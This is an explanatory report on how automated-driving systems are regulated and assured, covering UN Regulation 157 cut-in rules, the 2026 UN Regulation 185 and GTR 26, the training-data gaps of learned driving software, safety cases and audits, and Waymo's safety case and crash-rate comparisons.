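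Within 4 seconds of the request, the car must escalate the warning and add a vibration or similar signal. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", braking to a standstill with its hazard lights on. It stops in its own lane unless it can change lanes and reach a safer place. Systems that drive faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes.

The car also monitors whether the driver is available, from signs such as blinking and head movement. A driver who falls asleep may count as available for up to 30 seconds. The car may then warn for another 15 seconds before it issues the transition demand, and wait 10 more before it starts to stop. That adds up to 55 seconds, compared with at most 18 for an inattentive driver under Regulation 171. The longer delay is acceptable only if the software can drive safely by itself in the meantime. Driverless vehicles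 under UN Regulation 185 cannot rely on a driver to take over.

Sudden changes are harder to handle than motorway exits. If heavy rain starts without warning, the car may already be outside its domain when it signals the driver to take over, and it still has to drive for 10 seconds and then stop. The maker must therefore also state the physical limits within which the car can still complete a handover or a stop. A learned policy needs training data from outside its domain, including the weather in which it isn't supposed to drive.

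### Which cut-ins count as avoidable

An approved system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex offers two models of a competent and careful human driver as guidance for deciding which collisions are preventable. One driver brakes only in response to danger, while the other anticipates it and brakes in proportion to the risk.

In an example with the driver who only brakes, the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car in the next lane, at a steady 40 km/h, moves over in front of it. The gap closes at 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s.

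The model driver starts to assess the danger when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. Assessing it takes 0.4 seconds, and another 0.75 seconds pass before braking begins. During these 1.15 seconds the gap shrinks by

5.56 × 1.15 ≈ 6.4 m

The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to build up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The gap shrinks by another 2.9 m, and the closing speed falls to 3.28 m/s. At full braking, the distance needed to remove the rest is

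3.28² / (2 × 7.6) ≈ 0.7 m

The total is 10 m. If the gap is larger than this when the other car starts to leave its lane, the model driver avoids the collision and the cut-in counts as preventable. If the gap is smaller, the model driver hits the other car.

For this kind of cut-in, the regulation also has a binding formula. It applies if the other car keeps a constant, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The automated car must avoid the collision if

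TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

TTC, the time to collision, is the gap divided by the closing speed v. It is measured when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. At a closing speed of 5.56 m/s, the threshold is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 m.

The two distances refer to different moments. Suppose that the lane is 3.5 m wide and the other car is 1.8 m wide and moves sideways at 1 m/s. It then reaches the point at which the formula applies about 0.8 seconds after the model driver first notices it. By that time a gap of 10 m has shrunk to 5.7 m. The same calculation for three speed differences gives these minimum gaps at the point where the formula applies:

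| The other car is slower by | Gap the model driver needs | Gap above which the car must avoid a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 2.3 m | 1.6 m |
| 20 km/h | 5.7 m | 4.5 m |
| 30 km/h | 10.1 m | 8.7 m |

In these examples the binding rule requires more of the automated car than the model driver can manage, which is reasonable because a computer can start braking sooner than a person. But the comparison depends on assumptions such as how quickly the other car drifts over, since a slower drift gives the model driver more time. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found that the effect of the choice of scenario parameters on assessments under Regulation 157 depends on the type of scenario, the driver model and the test criteria.

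*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes basing more of this on data. It treats a collision as foreseeable if the real-life likelihood of the situation is above a threshold, which someone still has to choose. It then uses simulation to estimate how often a skilled driver would avoid the collision.

### What a passed test shows

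The approval authority chooses the speeds and gaps for the track tests. It must include difficult cut-ins and, where they exist, some in which no car could avoid a collision. In those cases, the car must not unreasonably change its control strategy just because a collision is coming.

A pass shows that the whole car, from sensors to brakes, reacted in time to that target on that track. This holds whether engineers wrote the software by hand or trained it, so the test restores part of the chain from hazard to test. A failure is more informative, because nobody can excuse it by arguing about the training data.

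It is harder to say what a pass implies about untested cut-ins. With a hand-written braking rule and accurate measurements of distance and speed, a car that stops in time at gaps of 5 m and 7 m will almost certainly do so at 6 m, and an assessor can read the rule to check. A learned detector has to find the other car in the camera image before any formula applies, and its success may depend on factors outside the test parameters, such as the car's colour or glare on its rear window. The formula contains only speeds and distances, so an assessor can't use it to decide which colours to test.

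Repeating the test helps only a little. By the rule of three, 30 clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of one in ten, and even this assumes that the runs are a random sample of the cut-ins on real roads. That assumption fails when an authority deliberately picks difficult gaps, though it has good reasons to do so.

The regulation relies on an audit of the maker's documents to cover untested conditions. The maker must show that the system does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. It must also show how the design prevents a single perception error from leading to a hazardous event. These requirements address the weakness of a learned detector more directly than the track tests do, but the authority checks the maker's argument only through spot checks and tests.

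### Inside the domain but outside the training data

An operating domain is a list of conditions that people can name. It may not match the training distribution, which is the mix of scenes in the network's training data, including how often each kind of scene occurs.

A manufacturer might declare that its system operates on motorways at up to 60 km/h, at any time of day, on wet or dry roads. This domain includes a wet motorway at dusk. In an invented example, the developer trained the network on 1,000 hours of video, of which 8% show wet roads and 3% show dusk. If wet roads are as common at dusk as at other times, only 2.4 hours show both. Those hours may not include a grey car cutting in through spray while the low sun reflects off the road. The scene may then be an out-of-distribution input, although it meets every condition the manufacturer declared.

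The car's domain check would not detect that the images differ from the training data. The map shows a motorway, the speed is below 60 km/h, and the maker has permitted wet roads, so the car would not ask the driver to take over. It would need a detector for out-of-distribution inputs. Conversely, at 61 km/h the car is outside its domain, even though the images are practically the same as at 60 km/h.

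Narrowing the domain makes the mismatch smaller. If the maker excludes rain, wet roads and darkness, the same 1,000 hours can cover the remaining kinds of scene more densely. Regulators can also narrow the domain, as the UN's vehicle-regulation forum did in 2025 when it limited routine lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025). Lower speeds also make the remaining errors less harmful, since a car at 130 km/h has 4.7 times the kinetic energy of the same car at 60 km/h.

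Narrowing the domain cannot close the gap completely. Two scenes can match on every attribute in ISO 34503 and still produce very different images. Traffic also changes after training, as new vehicle shapes and road signs appear. And the domain's limits bind only the automated car, not other road users. The law bans pedestrians from these roads, yet Regulation 157 requires the car, at speeds up to 60 km/h, to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h. It also requires a strategy for a vehicle coming the wrong way down the lane, so the UN evidently expects both to happen inside the domain.

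### What the narrow domain costs

BMW charged €5,110 for a system that worked only on motorways, in slow traffic and in dry weather above 3 °C. A commuter who drives mostly at 120 km/h would rarely have been able to use it. According to electrive, BMW and Mercedes concluded that level 3 was expensive and was useful in too few situations.

Manufacturers can widen a system's operating domain after the sale. In June 2025, the American arm of Mercedes-Benz announced a software update that made Drive Pilot available in more situations, including certain construction zones (MBUSA, 2025). A learned component needs new evidence for each such expansion, because cones, temporary markings and narrowed lanes may be rare in data collected for ordinary motorway driving.

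For now, both companies have turned to more capable level 2 systems. These can have a much wider operating domain because the driver supervises them, as with Tesla's system. Customers get help on more roads, but because they have to supervise, they may no longer watch a film in a traffic jam.

Mercedes is also developing a level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), the highest speed that Regulation 157 allows, according to WardsAuto. The required detection range rises from 46 m to 150 m, and a car at 150 m covers only about a tenth as many pixels in the same camera's image as it does at 46 m. A camera-based detector would need enough training examples of vehicles that appear this small, in every kind of weather and light that Mercedes includes in the domain.

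## The 2026 UN rules for driverless vehicles

Regulation 157 covers one kind of driving on one kind of road, and contains formulas that an assessor can test against. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two much broader sets of rules, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26). They cover any automated driving system (ADS) of level 3 or above, on any roads the maker includes in the system's operational design domain. Regulation 185 applies to cars, buses, lorries and small four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an online register of vehicle rules.

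Under both texts, the maker argues that its system is safe, and an authority or assessor examines the argument. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the maker's safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

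### Two treaties and one unfinished adoption

The two texts share their technical content but belong to different treaties, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) compares. Regulation 185 belongs to the 1958 Agreement, whose parties include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Regulations under this agreement bind the countries that apply them, and those countries recognise one another's approvals. GTR 26 belongs to the 1998 Agreement, which also includes the United States, China and Canada. The GTR is a template, and each country decides whether to make it national law.

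As of December 2026, no authority can grant an approval under Regulation 185, because the June vote did not bring it into force. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) formally notified the treaty's parties of the draft. Unless more than one fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, which should be around 30 January 2027. It will not bind a country that objects or gives notice that it won't apply the regulation from that date.

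UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would probably enter into force in about a month, but the formal notice takes precedence. The UN sent that notice five weeks after the vote, so the reporter may have mistaken the start of the objection period for the regulation's entry into force. GTR 26 may have added to the confusion, because it has no such waiting period. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) describes a procedure in which a vote in favour is enough to establish a global technical regulation. GTR 26 has therefore existed since June, but it binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into its own law.

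### How well the system has to drive

The January 2026 draft required the ADS to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary on the draft GTR by the law firm Sidley, the system must also not cause a collision, must detect and respond to objects and events relevant to driving, and must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid.

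Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft, so the draft has no counterpart to Regulation 157's cut-in formula. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records an amendment, proposed in May, that put a deceleration of 4 m/s² in a table on fallback in an annex of the GTR. But that figure limits how the car stops and doesn't measure how well it drives.

A guidance document drafted alongside the rules leaves makers to decide how to measure whether a system drives like a competent and careful driver. Under a revision summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, makers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, and no single approach is preferred. One maker might compare its system with the model driver from Regulation 157, which has a fixed reaction time. Another might compare its system's crash rate with that of human drivers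 in the same city. A learned policy could do well on the first measure and badly on the second, for instance if it brakes for cut-ins faster than any person could but drives into flooded underpasses.

Two organisations with different interests told NHTSA that the benchmark needs objective criteria. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants criteria that let manufacturers certify compliance and let the agency check it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, warned against writing the benchmark into law while researchers are still working out how to measure it.

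The Alliance also objected to the absolute ban on causing collisions, because sensors can be blocked and other road users are unpredictable. It would prefer a standard based on unreasonable risk. This objection is reasonable for any kind of software. A learned policy adds a problem of proof, because neither the network's weights nor a clean test record can establish that the policy will never cause a collision.

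### What the maker submits and what the authority does with it

The rules ask for five things. The table summarises them from the accounts of the draft by Sidley and Consumer Reports.

| Requirement | What the maker provides | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Processes for safety from development until the vehicles leave service | Reviews the documents and the results of audits |
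| Credible tests | Results from simulation, track and road, with reasons to trust each test environment | Judges whether the environments are suitable, and may ask for demonstrations or more tests |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence for each ADS feature | Evaluates the case and may run tests to confirm it |
| In-service monitoring | Reports of serious events and of longer trends | Checks whether the claims still hold on the road |
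| Data recording | A protected recorder, with standard output and help in interpreting it | Reads out the data after an event |

Under Regulation 185, a type approval authority does this work. Under GTR 26, a country may designate another assessor.

Sidley reports that the management system needs periodic independent audits, both internal and external. For a learned policy, an auditor could ask who decides that a set of training data is good enough, or pick a car at random and ask which data its network was trained on. A company that can't answer has a serious problem that no track test would reveal.

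Audits can also turn into checks that documents exist. The draft guidance called for manufacturers to actively develop and maintain staff competence through structured training. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a July 2026 proposal would replace this with a focus on whether training plans exist and are maintained. An auditor can confirm that a plan exists much more easily than that the engineers are competent.

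**Credible tests.** A maker can run millions of scenarios in simulation, so the authority needs to know whether the simulated results hold on real roads. One way to find out is to repeat some of the scenarios on a track. Suppose the simulator predicts that the car will stop 3 m short of a dummy, but on the track it stops 1 m short. The maker would then have to explain the difference before the authority relied on the other simulated runs.

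End-to-end systems are harder to test in simulation. A conventional planner receives a list of objects with positions and speeds, so a simulator only has to get those right. An end-to-end network receives camera images, and a simulator that models tyres and brakes accurately may still render spray or glare differently from how a real camera records it. The network may behave better or worse than it would on the road because of this difference.

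The Alliance complained that the credibility requirements are too prescriptive, in some cases covering the qualifications of individual staff who work with the simulator, and that the draft sets no benchmark for "sufficient" validation. The second complaint is more serious, because a maker can meet every simulator requirement and still not know when it has tested enough.

The authority can question any step in the maker's safety case and run its own tests to confirm selected claims. It has to choose those tests well, because it can repeat only a tiny part of the maker's testing.

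### After approval

In-service monitoring means the maker tracks how its vehicles behave on the road, investigates safety-relevant events and reports them. Unlike a runtime monitor, it can't intervene during a drive. According to Consumer Reports, the draft requires makers to notify the authority promptly of critical occurrences, report on significant and critical events within a short period, and report periodically on broader trends.

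The Alliance considers the thresholds too low. An injury counts if someone needs medical attention, which in its view could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. A crash also counts if the vehicle has to be towed, and a modern car may need a tow after minor damage to a sensor. Low thresholds produce more paperwork, but minor events are useful evidence because there are enough of them to count.

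Event counts also need to be paired with the distance driven. Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to require reporting of the miles driven with the ADS engaged, whether the system had left its operational design domain, and whether anyone had assisted it remotely. RDW gave a distance figure for Tesla without saying whether the system was always on.

An authority can learn still more quickly from safety performance indicators, which measure how safely a fleet drives. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as crashes and injuries, while leading indicators count what tends to come before them, such as following too closely. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented a test of leading indicators in October 2026 on SHRP2, a dataset of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The test used the area under the curve to measure how well each indicator separated crashes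 from normal driving. That area is the probability that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time to collision 0.832.

These are good scores, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would be false. An indicator with a score of 0.883 might flag 80% of crashes and 20% of normal driving. Suppose that 100 out of a million stretches of driving end in a crash. The indicator would flag 80 of those, plus about 200,000 harmless stretches, or 2,500 false alarms for every crash it flagged. An authority couldn't treat each flag as an incident, but it could watch for a rise in the flagged share after a software update, for example from 20% to 23%. The data also come from human drivers, and a learned policy may fail in ways that people rarely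 do, such as driving through a red light while far from any other car.

The data recorder is for investigating single events. Manufacturers must protect it against manipulation and make its contents available in standard formats. The May amendment to the GTR proposed recording images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. An investigator can use those images to see whether a pedestrian was visible to the camera, but needs much more than the images to find out why the network didn't brake.

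### How countries connect to the rules

The EU already has its own type approval rules for the ADS of fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. Inside Global Tech expected the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval framework soon after the UN vote. Commenting on draft EU rules, ETSC argued that if a vehicle may drive in several countries, an audit alone is not enough to verify that the system follows each country's traffic rules, a check that also matters under the UN approach. ETSC wants test drives in those countries, and tests of whether the vehicle recognises that it has crossed a border.

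Britain is writing national safety principles for automated vehicles. The UK government's June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles*, discusses the UN regulation and how to identify careful and competent behaviour. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working party in January that China's national regulation starts from the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions.

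The United States voted on GTR 26 as a party to the 1998 Agreement, which commits it to start a process for incorporating all or part of the text, or to explain in writing why it can't. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't transpose the text. Federal safety standards must be objective so manufacturers can certify their own vehicles against them, and a requirement to present a convincing argument is hard to self-certify. Consumer Reports fears that, without independent assessment, an American safety case would become a manufacturer's unreviewed statement about itself.

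For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a consultation scheduled to last a year. The new guidance may include chapters on safety management systems and safety cases. An American developer may follow GTR 26 anyway, because the documents it prepares for GTR 26 will also help it get approval in Europe or Japan.

### Machine learning and runtime monitors

The draft GTR prescribed no particular technology, so a maker may use a learned policy, including an end-to-end system, if it can justify it. The guidance document explains the requirements and adds no new obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the November 2026 version lists driving performance, management systems, test environments and safety cases among the topics, but does not list machine learning or runtime monitoring separately. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on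 Global Technical Regulation* (2026) notes that the forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027. Regulation 185 could therefore be in force for several weeks before the official guidance exists.

The rules still create a need for runtime monitors. An ADS has to handle failures and the limits of its operational design domain, and some part of the system has to detect when the vehicle must be brought to what the rules call a mitigated risk condition, for example by stopping on the hard shoulder. For out-of-distribution inputs, a maker might propose an internal monitor and cite it in its safety case. The authority would then have to decide for itself how strong that evidence is.

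A separate UN working group on artificial intelligence has been drafting a reference document on such questions. The draft describes risks over the life of a learned component and gives examples of how makers can manage them. An April version of its risk catalogue contained 23 risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They include distribution shift, where road scenes differ from those in training, and concept drift, where the right response to a scene changes after training. A new traffic rule could cause concept drift even if every street looked the same. A later draft also lists limited failure detection, which a runtime monitor is supposed to reduce.

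The carmakers' association, OICA, and the suppliers' association, CLEPA, submitted a shorter list of 14 risks. Britain instead proposed adding six risks about how companies organise their work, such as a lack of independence between the people who develop a network and the people who verify it.

In June the group reported that its draft document was unfinished (GlobalAutoRegs, *AI informal group status report to WP.29*), and it received another year to finish it. By July its chairs also wanted to restructure the text, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group now aims to finish in June 2027. The practices in the finished document will be illustrative, so an authority could use them to ask better questions but not as grounds for refusing an approval.

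### The dispute over end-to-end systems

In October 2026 Japan asked the group responsible for the ADS rules to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own provisions. In its paper, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan said that these systems respond flexibly to traffic, and that they cost less because they depend less on high-definition maps. It was concerned that it is hard to see how the systems reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour and to find the root cause of an accident.

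In a conventional system, separate programs detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path, and engineers can log what each program passes to the next. If the car hits a cyclist at a junction, the log might show that the detector found the cyclist but the next program predicted that she would stop. The engineers then know which program to correct, and the authority can test the correction. An end-to-end network may never record a separate prediction that the cyclist will stop. Investigators have the camera images and the steering and braking commands, with millions or billions of numbers in between.

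Investigators can try to reproduce the accident by feeding the recorded images back into the same version of the network. If the recording is complete, a deterministic network will give the same commands. But many driving networks also use what they computed in the preceding seconds, and the outcome may depend on small differences in timing or image compression. If the car brakes correctly in the replay, investigators can't tell whether a harmless difference changed the outcome or the replay left out the cause. If it fails again, they can change one thing at a time, perhaps the cyclist's jacket or the position of the sun, and see when it brakes. This can identify a condition under which the network fails, which may be enough to design a test even if it doesn't establish the cause.

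A regulator could improve reproducibility with stricter recording rules that require makers to keep every released network and enough sensor data to replay an event. Visibility is harder to achieve. If a rule required the system to explain its decisions, a developer could add a second output that names the objects the car has seen, but the network might not use that list to steer.

There is also a legal argument against special rules. The new working group that will revise Regulation 185 and GTR 26 must produce proposals that are performance-based and technology-neutral. A requirement that applied only to end-to-end systems would fit badly with that instruction. Japan's proposal avoids the conflict for the moment because it asks the group to identify the issues first, then discuss possible requirements, and only then amend the text. The group could also write a neutral rule, for example that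 any maker must be able to reproduce its system's decisions in a reported collision, though this would burden makers of end-to-end systems the most.

### A Dutch proposal to skip re-approval

Later that month the Netherlands proposed a different approach to the working group on AI. A maker would run an AI management system covering its data, model development, verification, change control and monitoring in operation. This would complement the management systems makers already need for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands said that regulators would then need no AI test procedures for specific products, and that makers would need no new approval when they update a model.

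RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, has to assess Tesla's software updates, so it knows what re-approval involves. Developers may retrain a network every few weeks, while an authority may need months to examine it properly. When a maker corrects a dangerous fault, the faulty version stays on the road until the update is approved. A test procedure written into a regulation today may also be poorly suited to the networks of 2030.

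However, retraining a network can also make some of its behaviour worse. If an authority audits a company every three years and the company releases a model every month, the authority relies on one audit to cover 36 networks that did not exist when the auditors visited. If the company's own tests miss a deterioration, the authority will learn of it from the in-service reports, after people have been exposed to it.

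A compromise would be to define which updates need a new approval. The working group's list of future topics includes system updates and thresholds. Since retraining may change every weight, the threshold for an end-to-end network would have to be based on its behaviour. For example, the maker could run the old and new networks on the same 100,000 recorded scenes and submit every scene in which their decisions differ. If the authority kept some scenes secret, the maker couldn't train the network to pass them.

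### Audits or pass/fail tests

A pass/fail test catches a bad product even if its maker has excellent documents. Results are easy to compare between countries because they are clear-cut, such as whether a car stops for a dummy. The public also seems to like the idea. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 59% of American adults strongly supported, and another 20% somewhat supported, a "vision test" to show that an automated vehicle detects and responds to people and objects as well as a human driver. But a fixed test covers few situations, and a developer who knows them can train for them.

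An audit can check things that no test can, such as whether anybody investigates near-misses, but it can't show that the network drives well. The Alliance argues that regulating processes sets no minimum level of safety performance and depends on the judgement of the people involved. Its members would rather avoid the audits, but the argument is sound, though limited. It applies especially to learned policies, because careful engineers can follow a good process and still produce a network that fails to detect a child in a dinosaur costume.

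Pass/fail tests alone would work no better for these policies. Regulation 185 lets the authority both audit the process and test the vehicle to confirm the maker's claims. Its main weakness is that it gives the authority little guidance on when the evidence is enough.

Much then depends on how capable the authority is. The draft regulation set a competence requirement for approval authorities. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked whether it also applied to authorities that only receive another country's approval, and the British representative answered that it applied only to those that grant one. This is practical, since small countries can't all employ experts on neural networks, but it means that a single authority's judgement can allow vehicles onto the roads of every country that applies the regulation.

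An authority may also have trouble getting the information. Many carmakers will probably buy their driving software from a specialist, and Britain has examined whether the supplier could get a separate approval for it. This would save authorities from repeating the same assessment for every car model. But Britain and its approval authority, the VCA, warn in a joint paper that companies might withhold information from one another and that legal responsibility could become unclear. With a learned policy, the carmaker might know about the cameras and brakes while only the supplier knew about the training data.

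Britain has also compared the requirements of Regulation 185 with the regulation's assessment section. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of Britain's paper of 30 September 2026, some requirements have no specific assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement. Britain asked whether to align the assessment section with the rest, simplify it, merge it into other sections, remove it or leave it unchanged. The revision group has until January 2029 to submit its proposals.

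An authority can still examine such a requirement when it reviews the safety case, but authorities have no agreed method for doing so. If the duty to respond to animals were one of these requirements, one authority might test the car with a dummy deer at dusk, while another might accept a two-paragraph description of the training data. Both approvals would be valid in every country that applies the regulation.

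## Waymo's driverless fleet: a safety case and a road record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo says they had driven 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. The cars rely heavily on neural networks to recognise other road users, predict what they will do and plan a path. No federal authority has to approve this software in advance, so Waymo decides when a new version is ready. It has published the outline of a safety case to explain why people should trust those decisions.

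### From the top claim to twelve criteria

The top claim in Waymo's safety case is that its taxi service poses no unreasonable risk. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), written by Waymo employees, explains how the company breaks this claim down. The claim covers the whole service, including the remote assistance staff. They answer queries sent by a car's software when it can't interpret a scene, but they do not steer the car.

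Waymo sorts hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot between two sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the vehicle drives, such as getting too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from other parts of running the service, such as badly secured cargo or an intruder in the car.

For each layer, Waymo sets acceptance criteria, the conditions that must hold before it accepts the remaining risk. Some apply to single events and others to rates over many miles. Favarò and colleagues want both, because a system can behave poorly in one kind of situation and still have a good overall rate.

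*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) lists twelve criteria. Several concern procedures, such as cybersecurity, hazard analysis and the tracking of known faults. For others, which measure driving, Waymo compares its cars' predicted crash rate with that of human drivers, tests the software in simulated conflicts, checks whether it obeys traffic rules, and counts how often cars stop in the wrong place and hold up traffic.

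None of the twelve criteria deals specifically with training data. The 2025 paper presents criteria that suit any technology and does not cover development practices. An assessor of a learned driver would also want to see the part of the safety argument that covers those practices.

### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists the topics that a safety case for an autonomous product has to cover, from sensor faults and machine learning to maintenance. It sets no required braking distance or maximum crash rate. A developer who thinks a topic doesn't apply has to justify leaving it out. Someone independent of the development team then assesses whether the argument is complete and supported by the evidence.

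A safety case suits learned software because a developer can argue that a pedestrian detector is good enough without first defining every possible pedestrian. But a skilled writer can make a persuasive case for an unsafe system. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has warned that people tend to write safety cases after the fact and fill them with favourable evidence. Waymo tries to prevent this partly by dividing the work. According to Favarò and colleagues, certified safety experts who did not develop or run the tests write the case, the owners of the tests correct factual errors, and another reviewer looks for bias. All of these people work for Waymo, however.

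UL 4600 covers the whole product. For the learned components, researchers at the University of York published a more detailed method in 2021, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages:

1. Engineers define what the component does and which hazards it can contribute to.
2. They turn those hazards into safety requirements for the model.
3. They specify, collect and check the data.
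4. They train the model.
5. They verify it on data that played no part in its development.
6. They install it in the full system and test it there.

Each stage of AMLAS produces part of the argument and its evidence, and a team that finds a problem at one stage returns to an earlier one. At the data stage, developers must show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They must also argue why the data are an acceptable substitute for the missing definition of a pedestrian, which AMLAS doesn't supply.

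### One branch, from claim to training data

Waymo writes its claims in ordinary language and presents them in tables. The example below traces one branch for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. The first two rows follow Waymo's published approach, while the last two follow AMLAS and use invented details.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi service poses no unreasonable risk | Waymo has found the important hazards in each layer and meets a criterion for each | This branch and all the others |
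| The car handles the pedestrian at least as well as an attentive, sober driver would | Such a driver is a fair benchmark, and the simulated scenes cover the ways in which people step out | Scores for this group of scenes, and track runs that check the simulator |
| The detector finds a half-hidden child in time | Detection within 0.3 seconds leaves enough distance to brake | Delays and misses on recordings kept out of training |
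| The training data suit this task | They are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Counts of half-hidden children by height, light and weather, and a second team's check of the labels |

An assessor can challenge any row. For example, the developer might have recorded 40,000 half-hidden children but only 30 of them at dusk in the rain. The developer would then have to collect more recordings, exclude those conditions or explain why 30 are enough. The last row is the hardest to defend, because nobody knows for certain which features of a scene affect the network's output.

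On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a girl who ran into the road near her primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, with more than five times the impact energy.

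The car did well by that benchmark, but the comparison places the human driver in the same situation, so it tests how quickly the car braked, not whether 17 mph was a sensible speed. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and a careful driver might already have slowed down. NHTSA is therefore investigating how the cars are supposed to behave near schools at drop-off time. Favarò and colleagues themselves, in their 2023 paper, used driving more slowly where the view is blocked as an example of a safety measure.

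### Who approves a release

Each test method has an owner, who reports on how the new software performed. A steering committee of senior managers reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. A Safety Board then decides whether to release the software and under what limits. It can introduce the software in stages, cap the fleet's mileage, divide the miles between cities, or exclude conditions such as dense fog.

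The board weighs the criteria by judgement, and none formally outranks the others. This is reasonable, since no formula can combine a cybersecurity weakness with a crash rate. But outsiders can't tell whether a release passed comfortably or narrowly, because the 2025 paper gives no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Waymo fixes its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to adjust them to the results. However, the same board approves both the targets and the release.

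In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance. EVMagz reports that the auditors used a best practice from the Autonomous Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and ISO 15026-2, a general standard for assurance arguments. Neither is UL 4600. Waymo described the audit as a check of its "methods and processes". Such a check can confirm that Waymo sets its targets in advance, but not that any particular version of the software drives safely.

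### What 271 million miles can show

Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it published. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
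|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. The human benchmark is a more likely source of error. Waymo builds it from police crash records and estimates of miles driven, counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also raises the benchmark for injury crashes, because police never hear about roughly 32% of them. Without that correction, the reduction would still be 74%.

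Waymo's own staff did the analysis. Their method has passed peer review, most recently in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million miles. The analysis uses crash reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

Philip Koopman, UL 4600's main author and a longtime Carnegie Mellon University engineer, objects to using the average human driver as a benchmark because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive drivers cover, so it can't calculate their crash rate. It compares its software with such a driver only in simulation.

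The cars are also newer than average, but this seems to explain little of their lower claim rate. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with claims for recent cars that have modern driver assistance. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those cars, and 88% and 92% fewer than all human drivers, according to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

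The reduction also depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169, perhaps because careful driving can do little about an inattentive driver behind the car.

Waymo's fleet has driven enough miles to estimate its overall rate of injuries and now also of serious injuries. Minor crashes are plentiful but harder to compare with those of human drivers, because Waymo must report every contact that allegedly causes damage, while most drivers who dent a bumper never call the police. In June 2025, Waymo refocused its website on the most severe outcomes, but data on less severe ones can still be downloaded (Waymo, 2025).

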